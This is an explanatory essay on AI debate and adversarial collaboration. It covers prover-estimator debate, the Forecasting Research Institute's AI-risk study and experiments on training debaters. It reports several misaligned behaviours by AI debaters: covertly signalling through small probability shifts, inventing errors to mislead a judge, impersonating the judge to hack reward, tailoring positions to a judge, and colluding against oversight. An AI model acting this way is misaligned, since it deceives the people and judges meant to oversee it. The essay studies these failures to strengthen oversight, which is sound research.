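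They study this in a formal model of debate. Debater A claims that a long computation with some random steps will probably output yes. The judge can't run the computation, so A goes through it one step at a time and states the probability that the next digit is 1. Debater B may challenge any of these numbers. The judge then tests that single step and rules against A if the number is wrong by at least 1/(4d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. The judge has to allow some error because even an honest debater can only estimate the probabilities.

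A can use this tolerance to send a signal. Let Q be +1 if neglected maintenance caused the damage and −1 if it did not. Instead of its honest estimate p, A reports

p + ΔQ

at every step. If Δ is smaller than 1/(16d), an honest B will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and A's chance of winning barely changes. But the small shifts all point the same way. Over T steps, the transcript reveals an amount of information about Q that grows at least in proportion to

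h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the judge's initial uncertainty about Q in bits. This measures what someone could work out from the transcript, and a human judge may not notice it.

This particular signal probably matters only in very long debates. In the model, d is at least 150, so Δ has to be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million steps. A debater using ordinary language has much more freedom, because it can choose among many true arguments instead of adjusting a number in the fourth decimal place, but the theorem doesn't measure how much that freedom matters.

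Holland and colleagues propose letting B challenge A's average error over the last W steps as well as its error in a single step. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a steady shift remains, so the judge can catch a shift as small as 1/(d√W). Under this check, A wins at least 60 per cent of the time if its claim is true and its reports are honest, and less than 1 per cent of the time if its reports contain a shift of that size. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps, and a longer window means more work for the judge. The check covers only the reported numbers, so it would not expose a debater who left out a true fact about the bridge.

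### What fuller disclosure would cost

One answer to selective evidence is full disclosure, which requires each side to hand over everything it has. A would have to produce all five cold-cache runs. This works well for short records, but an AI system can generate millions of lines of logs, and a dishonest debater could comply and still bury the important line among them. The judge would need help finding it, and the opponent is the most obvious source of that help.

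When both debaters can search the same files, as they could in the hidden-text experiments, each has the chance and a reason to find what the other left out. But this check depends on the opponent's skill, as the badly chosen quotations show, and it fails when the omission doesn't affect who wins. In the bridge debate, B gains nothing by pointing out that the evidence about maintenance is one-sided, because the judge will decide only whether the bridge is unsafe. The judge could reward B separately for exposing misleading impressions, though B might then invent some.

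Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer with access to all the files may also send confidential code to another company's model. They advise against such reviews for sensitive code unless the reviewer runs locally, which ARIS did not yet support.

Under a narrower right to request data, the judge or the opponent names a missing item, and the other side has to produce it or explain why it can't. Courts already hear such requests in cases about AI systems, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists the usual objections. Companies argue that disclosure would violate users' privacy, cost too much or be technically impossible. The parties also dispute who should pay, what form the access should take and whether the company had to keep its logs and old model versions. But some requests succeed. In the Armstrong case, which concerned a budget tool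 and relied partly on the US Medicaid Act, the people challenging the tool obtained its methods, training data and variable weights under an order for full access.

| Rule | What it can expose | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Runs that one side discarded | An important item buried in a large record | Storage and reading time |
| Equal access | Omissions that hurt the opponent | Omissions that do not affect who wins | Private code or data reach another system |
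| Right to request data | Gaps that someone can name | Gaps that nobody thinks of | Delay and disputes over refusals |

The consultancies show why a judge should not have to ask a debater for evidence. A consultant who is hiding a passage will not produce it when asked, and a judge who treats every failure to produce evidence as a sign of guilt will punish honest consultants who have nothing more to show. The judge should be able to ask whoever holds the record instead. In the dispute over the patch, neutral software could do every run, keep the logs and let A, B and the judge search them. This would take few resources for 40 runs of one program. The software would also have to be the only way to run the test, since otherwise A could practise in private and request an official run only when it expected a favourable result.

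## Disputes that no experiment can settle

A and B can settle their disagreement about the patch because anyone can run the program again. Many claims that need oversight can't be tested this way. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to guide anyone now. Two scholars can accept all the same documents and still disagree about what their author meant. An argument with thousands of steps may be too long for anyone to check in full.

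### A template for theoretical disputes

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), written by a philosopher and a physicist, proposes a procedure for disputes of this kind. McQueen and Müller had found no journal article in philosophy that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute. Books of philosophical debates are common, but the contributors mostly write separate essays and replies.

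The template has an advocate, who defends a theory T, and a critic. T can also be an argument, a proof or a policy proposal, and a neutral mediator is optional. There are five steps:

1. The two sides identify the points where the critic thinks T is weakest. They try to agree on what would answer each concern and what would show that T needs revision.
2. The critic states the strongest version of T in their own words and practises defending it, for instance in talks. The advocate supervises and corrects misunderstandings.
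3. The critic develops objections to this version, and the advocate checks that each one really applies to it.
4. The advocate answers the objections using only the concepts and arguments in existing publications on T. The two sides repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as they need to.
5. The collaboration ends when at least one side makes a defined concession. The critic may concede that the advocate has met an objection without changing T, though only with a new and non-obvious argument. Or the advocate may concede that T needs revisions or new concepts.

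The second step guards against the caricatures that Kahneman complained about. The restriction in the fourth step makes it harder for the advocate to alter T quietly under pressure, as theorists can when they blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption. The advocate may still add to T, but the two sides publish any addition as a concession.

McQueen and Müller settle for partial concessions because they think it is often unrealistic to expect an advocate to abandon a deep theory or a critic to give up all doubt. The survey by Isch and colleagues showed that even disputants who have run an experiment together rarely go that far. A defined concession at least gives the collaborators something new to publish.

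Neither outcome establishes whether T is true. Both outcomes keep T, either intact or revised, and a critic's concession covers only the objections they could think of in the time available. The template also treats the collaboration as not yet successful if the advocate answers every objection with familiar arguments, although one would expect this if T were sound and well understood.

McQueen and Müller developed the template through two projects in which they swapped roles. In one, McQueen defended a proposal he had worked out with David Chalmers. It uses integrated information theory to link consciousness to quantum collapse, in which a system goes from a combination of several states to just one of them. Müller questioned whether the idea could remain testable, as its supporters claimed. With Ian Durham as mediator, they built the simplest test case they could and found that the equations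 need a surprisingly large number of extra terms if different conscious experiences are to collapse at different rates.

In the other project, Müller defended his own theory, Algorithmic Idealism, which tries to derive physics from the states of observers. McQueen first stated the theory's strongest version under Müller's supervision, then raised objections to its conceptual foundations and its treatment of paradoxes about observers.

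The quantum project produced a specific result about a drawback of a theory, which an exchange of essays might have missed. But these projects do not test the template, because McQueen and Müller based it on what had worked in them. No one has yet shown that it works for disputants who are less willing to cooperate.

### Forecasters who understood each other and still disagreed

The template depends on each side understanding the other, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, had already seen that understanding alone can achieve little. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

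The study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

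The project lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led most of the calls.

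Volunteers without this support often give up. The blog Slate Star Codex held contests in which people who disagreed about a question wrote a joint essay on it. Many teams dropped out, and participants found that coordinating the work took a lot of effort.

The institute's participants barely moved towards each other.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
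| Median, before and after | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 25%, then 20% |
| Mean, before and after | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 28.4%, then 23.8% |
| Range afterwards | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

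Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of the other side's arguments largely matched the other side's own list. However, the sceptics left out one concerned participant's argument that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

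The missing argument matters because it mirrors the sceptics' own, which was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If extinction needs ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If survival needs ten such steps instead, the probability of extinction is about 89 per cent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

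### Why the cruxes explained so little

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33. The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

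Part of the reason is mathematical. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, a consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of their possible later ones:

P(U) = P(C) P(U | C) + P(not C) P(U | not C).

A sceptic who puts U at 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent.

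The two sides also have to disagree about the crux itself. Let a be a concerned participant's estimate, and let a₁ and a₀ be what it would become if the crux came true or did not. Let s, s₁ and s₀ be the same for a sceptic. If both give the crux the same probability q, then

q|a₁ − s₁| + (1 − q)|a₀ − s₀| ≥ |a − s|,

so the average gap afterwards is at least as large as the gap now. Opponents can expect to converge only on a question whose answer they predict differently, which is also what makes an experiment useful.

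Rosenberg and colleagues suggest other reasons. What happens in seven years may reveal little about the following seventy, and better cruxes may exist. Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked what they would think if an AI system resisted shutdown, worried participants might picture a system that defies a powerful government, while sceptics might picture a harmless case that only technically met the definition.

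The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

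The groups were closer on longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Severe harm was a broader category that included large falls in population or well-being. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in about 2045.

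These forecasts rested on different assumptions about how to predict the future. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

### What the institute has found since

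Checking whose short-term forecasts come true might settle such a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to check forecasts from the larger 2022 tournament from which it had recruited the sceptics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers became known.

Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

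This does not show that the experts were right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People with accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks than others. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

Superforecasters have meanwhile moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a separate panel that rated the effect AI will have had by 2040. On the panel's scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. The sceptics of 2023 had said that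 real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. This shift came during a period of rapid progress, but the ratings alone can't show what caused it.

The pace of AI progress also seems to affect estimates of risk more than the weak cruxes of 2023 suggested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. These experts were a different group from the concerned participants of 2023 and considered a less extreme catastrophe, so the figures do not show whether the original gap has closed.

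The disagreement about long arguments also persists. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on such arguments because it was predicting a break with history, which requires more explanation. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument. The superforecasters' poor results on AI progress weaken that reply but do not show that the group's argument is correct.

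### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

AI debate also depends on whether a judge can trust a long argument. In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could always say which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where he can't. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard subclaims. Both debaters may know that one subclaim is false, but neither can feasibly find out which.

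Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,024 blocks and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her 1,024 claims is false. To pursue the false claim to the end, Bob would have to factor N, which nobody knows how to do quickly with ordinary computers. If he picks a block at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right one, and even then he faces another huge search inside it.

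The judge can't just believe Bob that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 claims at random, the chance of finding the false one is about 2 per cent. Otherwise, the judge can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

In this example, Bob might still convince the judge by explaining why his test is reliable and why factors are hard to find. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally when people debated physics problems in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. In such cases, the debater with the right answer may have only a trained intuition that something is wrong, which is hard to prove to a judge.

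One earlier solution was to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form that a person could judge. This leaves nowhere to hide a flaw, but it loses the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate and change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A round works as follows:

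1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. There she says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right, and breaks it down further.

After the last round, the judge decides one small claim directly. Alice's score in each round is

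w × g × (o − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion and o is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The value of g is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. In the last round, the judge supplies o. Before that, a computer picks truth values for the new subclaims at random, using Bob's own probabilities, and works out whether the claim follows from them. Alice therefore gains when she correctly spots that Bob's new figures don't fit his old one. Whatever she gains in these rounds, Bob loses.

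Suppose that Alice's claim rests on ten subclaims, that exactly one is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob can consistently say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 0.9 chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 0.9 is too low, and the judge checks it. Leaving out the weight, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is

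0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice does no better by saying "too high". But if all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. Bob loses nothing by raising a vague doubt about an obfuscated argument, but he loses something if the argument is sound. The judge could not tell the obfuscated argument from the sound one by reading them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing software. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but can tell where bugs are likely. If Alice has to raise the reviewer's confidence, she has a reason to supply enough tests to show the code works, even if no single test would be convincing.

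### What the protocol guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she can expect a total score of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. Here d is the depth of the debate, meaning the number of times Alice can break a claim down, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive her argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice is not always honest, there is a Bob who can hold her average score to at most

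P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. If η is negligible, an Alice who is right on 60 per cent of questions can average at most about 60 per cent of the score an honest Alice is guaranteed, so training for a higher score favours right answers. Bob doesn't need far more computing power than Alice. Earlier guarantees for this kind of debate relied on debaters having unlimited computing power, an assumption that hid the problem of obfuscated arguments.

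A suitable argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drug trials. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Someone has to overturn at least ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If they overturn ten at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 60 essential steps fails if any one step is wrong. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1/60 chance of being wrong and the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 60.

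Stability also affects how long training takes. If a debate had three rounds with nine subclaims each, and Bob had to challenge subclaims at random, he would find a single flaw about once in 9³ = 729 debates. With a ρ of 3, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after roughly 3³ = 27 debates. This advantage disappears if ρ is as large as the number of subclaims.

An honest Alice with only an unstable argument may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't separate true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. The second part of the theorem holds without stability, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and keeping the protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

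The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and that the judge's final decisions be right. The result concerns average scores over many questions, so it does not establish who is right in a particular debate.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. The bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million, so Alice would have to split a wide argument, like the one about drug trials, across several rounds with fewer subclaims each. And although the theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, the proof constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

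The original version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the features that an experiment with language models should copy, but the support for the protocol so far is mathematical.

### Concession and reward

The template and the protocol treat an obfuscated argument differently. Under the template, a critic who can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere gives the advocate no objection to answer. The collaboration then never meets its condition for success and the two sides have nothing to publish, which is frustrating but better than a wrong verdict. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express the same suspicion as a set of probabilities, and Alice has to beat them.

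McQueen and Müller rely on good faith. The advocate supervises both the statement of T and the objections to it, so a dishonest advocate could dismiss a sound objection as a misunderstanding or stay silent about a weakness the critic has missed. A mediator might notice the false dismissal but probably not the silence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice will lie whenever lying benefits her, and set the scores so that on average it doesn't. A concession would mean little in their game, since Bob never has to admit anything and needn't understand why the claim is false.

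This makes the protocol more a way of training AI systems than of informing people. At the end of a debate, the judge has decided one small claim and has a score only loosely related to the truth of the main claim. A successful theoretical collaboration gives readers the strongest version of T, the objections that survived, and either a new defence or a revision. Someone deciding whether to act on a single long argument would find these more useful than the debate's result, provided they could trust the two sides.

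Neither approach would have resolved the disagreement over AI risk. The sceptics, somewhat like Bob, gave a modest probability to each step towards catastrophe. Under the protocol, the concerned group would have had to choose a step where that probability was too low and break it down until a judge could settle it. But no judge in 2023 could say whether advanced AI systems will develop dangerous goals, however finely anyone divided the question. Using the template, each side could have recorded which arguments it found hardest to answer, but this would not have changed the estimates.

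## How AI debaters differ from rival scientists

Adversarial collaborations between scientists rely on several unwritten conditions. Each scientist has volunteered, believes in the theory they defend, and trained in a different laboratory from their rival. The arbiter's findings also don't reshape how either scientist thinks. AI debaters may meet none of these conditions. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, because debate can partly replace trust with rewards, and AI systems can do some things that human disputants can't.

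### Good faith

Scientists volunteer for adversarial collaborations, and respondents to the survey by Isch and colleagues advised choosing an opponent who cares about the truth. AI debaters don't volunteer, and their operator may not know whether they will argue honestly. A model that is honest in ordinary use might still mislead a judge when its job is to win. If it did so in one debate in a thousand, a million training debates would include about 1,000 dishonest ones.

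Supporters of debate reply that the method doesn't need good faith if honesty is the easiest way to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this by training one model to play both Alice, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution before a weaker model judges it. In some runs, Alice was instructed to give a wrong answer. At first she obeyed, occasionally revealing to the judge that she was supposed to be wrong. Later in training she ignored the instruction, apparently because correct solutions were easier to defend, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in runs without it.

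Training did not eliminate every kind of dishonesty. When the researchers weakened the judge and told Bob to mislead it, he kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. Instructions to be honest also lost their effect during training. Bob's usual prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm a correct solution, but he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, when he behaved just like a version of Bob that the researchers had told to attack.

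So the reward affected the debaters' behaviour more than their assigned character did. This is encouraging only when the reward favours honesty, which it did for Alice but not for Bob. The researchers also call their instructions a fairly mild test. A model that had acquired a dishonest aim during training might not give it up as easily.

### Assigned and chosen positions

A scientist who defends a theory for decades usually believes it, and that belief is some evidence in its favour. A debater's position carries no such evidence if a coin decides which answer it defends. Suppose instead that the debater picks one of two answers, and that it picks the true one with probability q. If the judge started out undecided, the choice alone makes the odds on that answer

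q / (1 − q).

With q at 0.8, the odds are four to one before the debater has argued anything.

Many debate experiments have nevertheless assigned the sides, because this guarantees a disagreement and lets researchers count how often the correct side wins. It can also make a model argue against its inclinations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater, in debates about supersonic aircraft and similar subjects, to keep to a line of argument that fitted its general stance. The researchers feared that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

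If both debaters can choose which answer to defend, they may pick the same one and have nothing to debate. The design by Elasky and colleagues allows for this by letting the critic endorse the proposed solution. Both sides can then win, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is false.

Letting AI debaters choose their side does not guarantee that they argue sincerely, though. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four language models "believed" about 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it would rather defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution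 was given a judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when no judge was described.

A debater's choice of position is better evidence if it has to choose before it learns anything about the judge, because it then can't tailor the choice to that judge. Scientists can be tempted to do this too, but others would soon notice a researcher who changed theories to suit each arbiter.

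Carro and colleagues also had the models argue both sides of every question before a judge with no assigned personality. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was also a language model, and on a typical question it picked the same side in about 85 per cent of the debates, whichever models were arguing. The judge probably had opinions of its own, and if the debaters tended to share them, a debater defending its own opinion was often arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

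This explanation would also fit the otherwise odd result that the winning arguments were not the better-made ones. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments for quality, it rated those that went against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

### Errors that two debaters share

Latham and Erez found the cause of their conflict because they had trained in different places and ran their experiments differently, so each could notice something that the other took for granted. Two copies of one model lack this advantage because they have the same assumptions.

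As with panels of judges, using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In a test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Across a larger set of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). They were much less correlated (0.07) between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

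These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a second model would miss the first one's mistake. Let a be the first model's error rate, b the second's and r the correlation between their errors. When the first model is wrong, the probability that the second is wrong too is

b + r√[b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a].

The table applies this to a first model that errs 8 per cent of the time. The small open-weight models erred about 34 per cent of the time.

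| Second model | Misses the first model's error | Objects when the first model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and fully independent | 8% | 8% |
| Leading model from another company | 60% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 45% | 33% |

The small model would catch more errors than the leading one, but it would also object to a third of the correct answers. A false objection does little harm if the judge can check it, for example by running a program on an input that is supposed to crash it, but it does a lot of harm if the judge takes it on trust. The figures come from models acting as judges, so they are only a guide to how debaters would perform.

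*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A lone dissenter loses a majority vote, but in a debate it could cite the statute, provided that the operator had picked it as a debater. If both debaters were copies of a model that made the common mistake, neither would dissent.

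Even different kinds of AI system can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another type of AI judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which differences in provider or architecture did not guarantee that models failed independently.

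In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker from another model family would help when the models had opposing roles. In their "Tribunal", one model looks for quotations that bear on a claim and another looks for counter-evidence. Software confirms that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing which model proposed it or what it was meant to show. Finally, software computes a verdict or returns none.

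When the Tribunal gave a verdict, it was right 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Using an auditor from another model family did not make these verdicts more accurate, nor did it reduce how much the Tribunal's errors overlapped with those of a single model reading the same evidence. Assigning opposing roles also worked no better than simple repetition. One small model alone was right about 186 of 300 claims. Replacing its answers with the Tribunal's verdicts, where there were any, raised this to 195, while asking the model five times and taking the majority answer raised it to 196 at a similar cost. All the models were fairly small and the two sides never answered each other, so stronger models that did respond to each other might do better.

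A critic may not need different knowledge from the proposer if its role makes it search differently. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) argue that a language model tends to produce the familiar answer by default, and that assigning it an opposing role makes it produce coherent arguments it would otherwise be unlikely to generate. They report no experiment, but in the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics that were copies of the proposer still often helped the judge. A copy can presumably catch slips when it looks for them, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that follows from a belief it shares with the proposer.

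### Whether debaters would cooperate

Two copies of one model might also help each other deceive the judge. The scoring is supposed to prevent this. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice's score is r, the share of the judge's votes that accept her solution, and Bob's score is 1 − r. The scores always add up to 1, so Alice and Bob can't raise both by working together.

The argument assumes that the debaters care only about the score. If both wanted an unsafe program to be approved, Bob could praise it and accept a low score. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that debaters that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude.

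Training should make collusion harder to start. If Bob usually goes easy on Alice but occasionally attacks a real flaw, the attack earns him a higher reward, and training makes such attacks more likely. A single debate between models that have finished training doesn't correct collusion in this way. The researchers therefore suggest training models to debate while they are still too well behaved to collude, and only later using occasional full debates to check their work. Nobody has shown that this order works against models that are trying to hide their aims. One obstacle is that training can't reinforce attacks a model never makes.

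### Training on the judge's verdict

An arbiter's conclusions may disappoint a scientist, but a judge's verdicts directly change an AI debater during training. The debater receives thousands of verdicts, and each makes it slightly more likely to repeat the strategy that won. If the judge has a weakness, training will tend to produce arguments that exploit it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could help a judge. The researchers used questions about stories the judge could not read and assigned each side an answer. At each turn of a practice debate, the model being trained wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers continued the debate from each version to the end, then trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident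 in the model's assigned answer. After training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant in the same way made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

They also compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy across all stages of training.

| What the judge used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
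| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from judges hearing both sides. Letting the debaters reply added at most two points, and judges were just as accurate in debates with a single round of speeches, so refutation contributed little to the result.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had never faced, much better than the consultants' did. The consultants had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge, which helps a speaker less when there is an opponent.

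Later experiments trained models to solve problems rather than defend assigned answers. Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work the DeepMind researchers discuss, used mathematics problems with a proposer, a critic and a much weaker judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and more so than in a consultancy, but the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it sometimes called a solution correct at first, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

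The solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse, which is possible as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Most of its verdicts on correct solutions are then mistaken, but a correct solution still receives twice as much reward on average, so training still favours it. The DeepMind researchers point out that the model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting the length of its reasoning.

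The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and a stronger model to study reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. Alice's scores kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, because Alice had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. About 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained such comments less than a third of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent of the way. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

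With Bob in the game, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. Debate thus recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the difference. The gain of two points is small, and the researchers warn that their statistics make it look more certain than it is, because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

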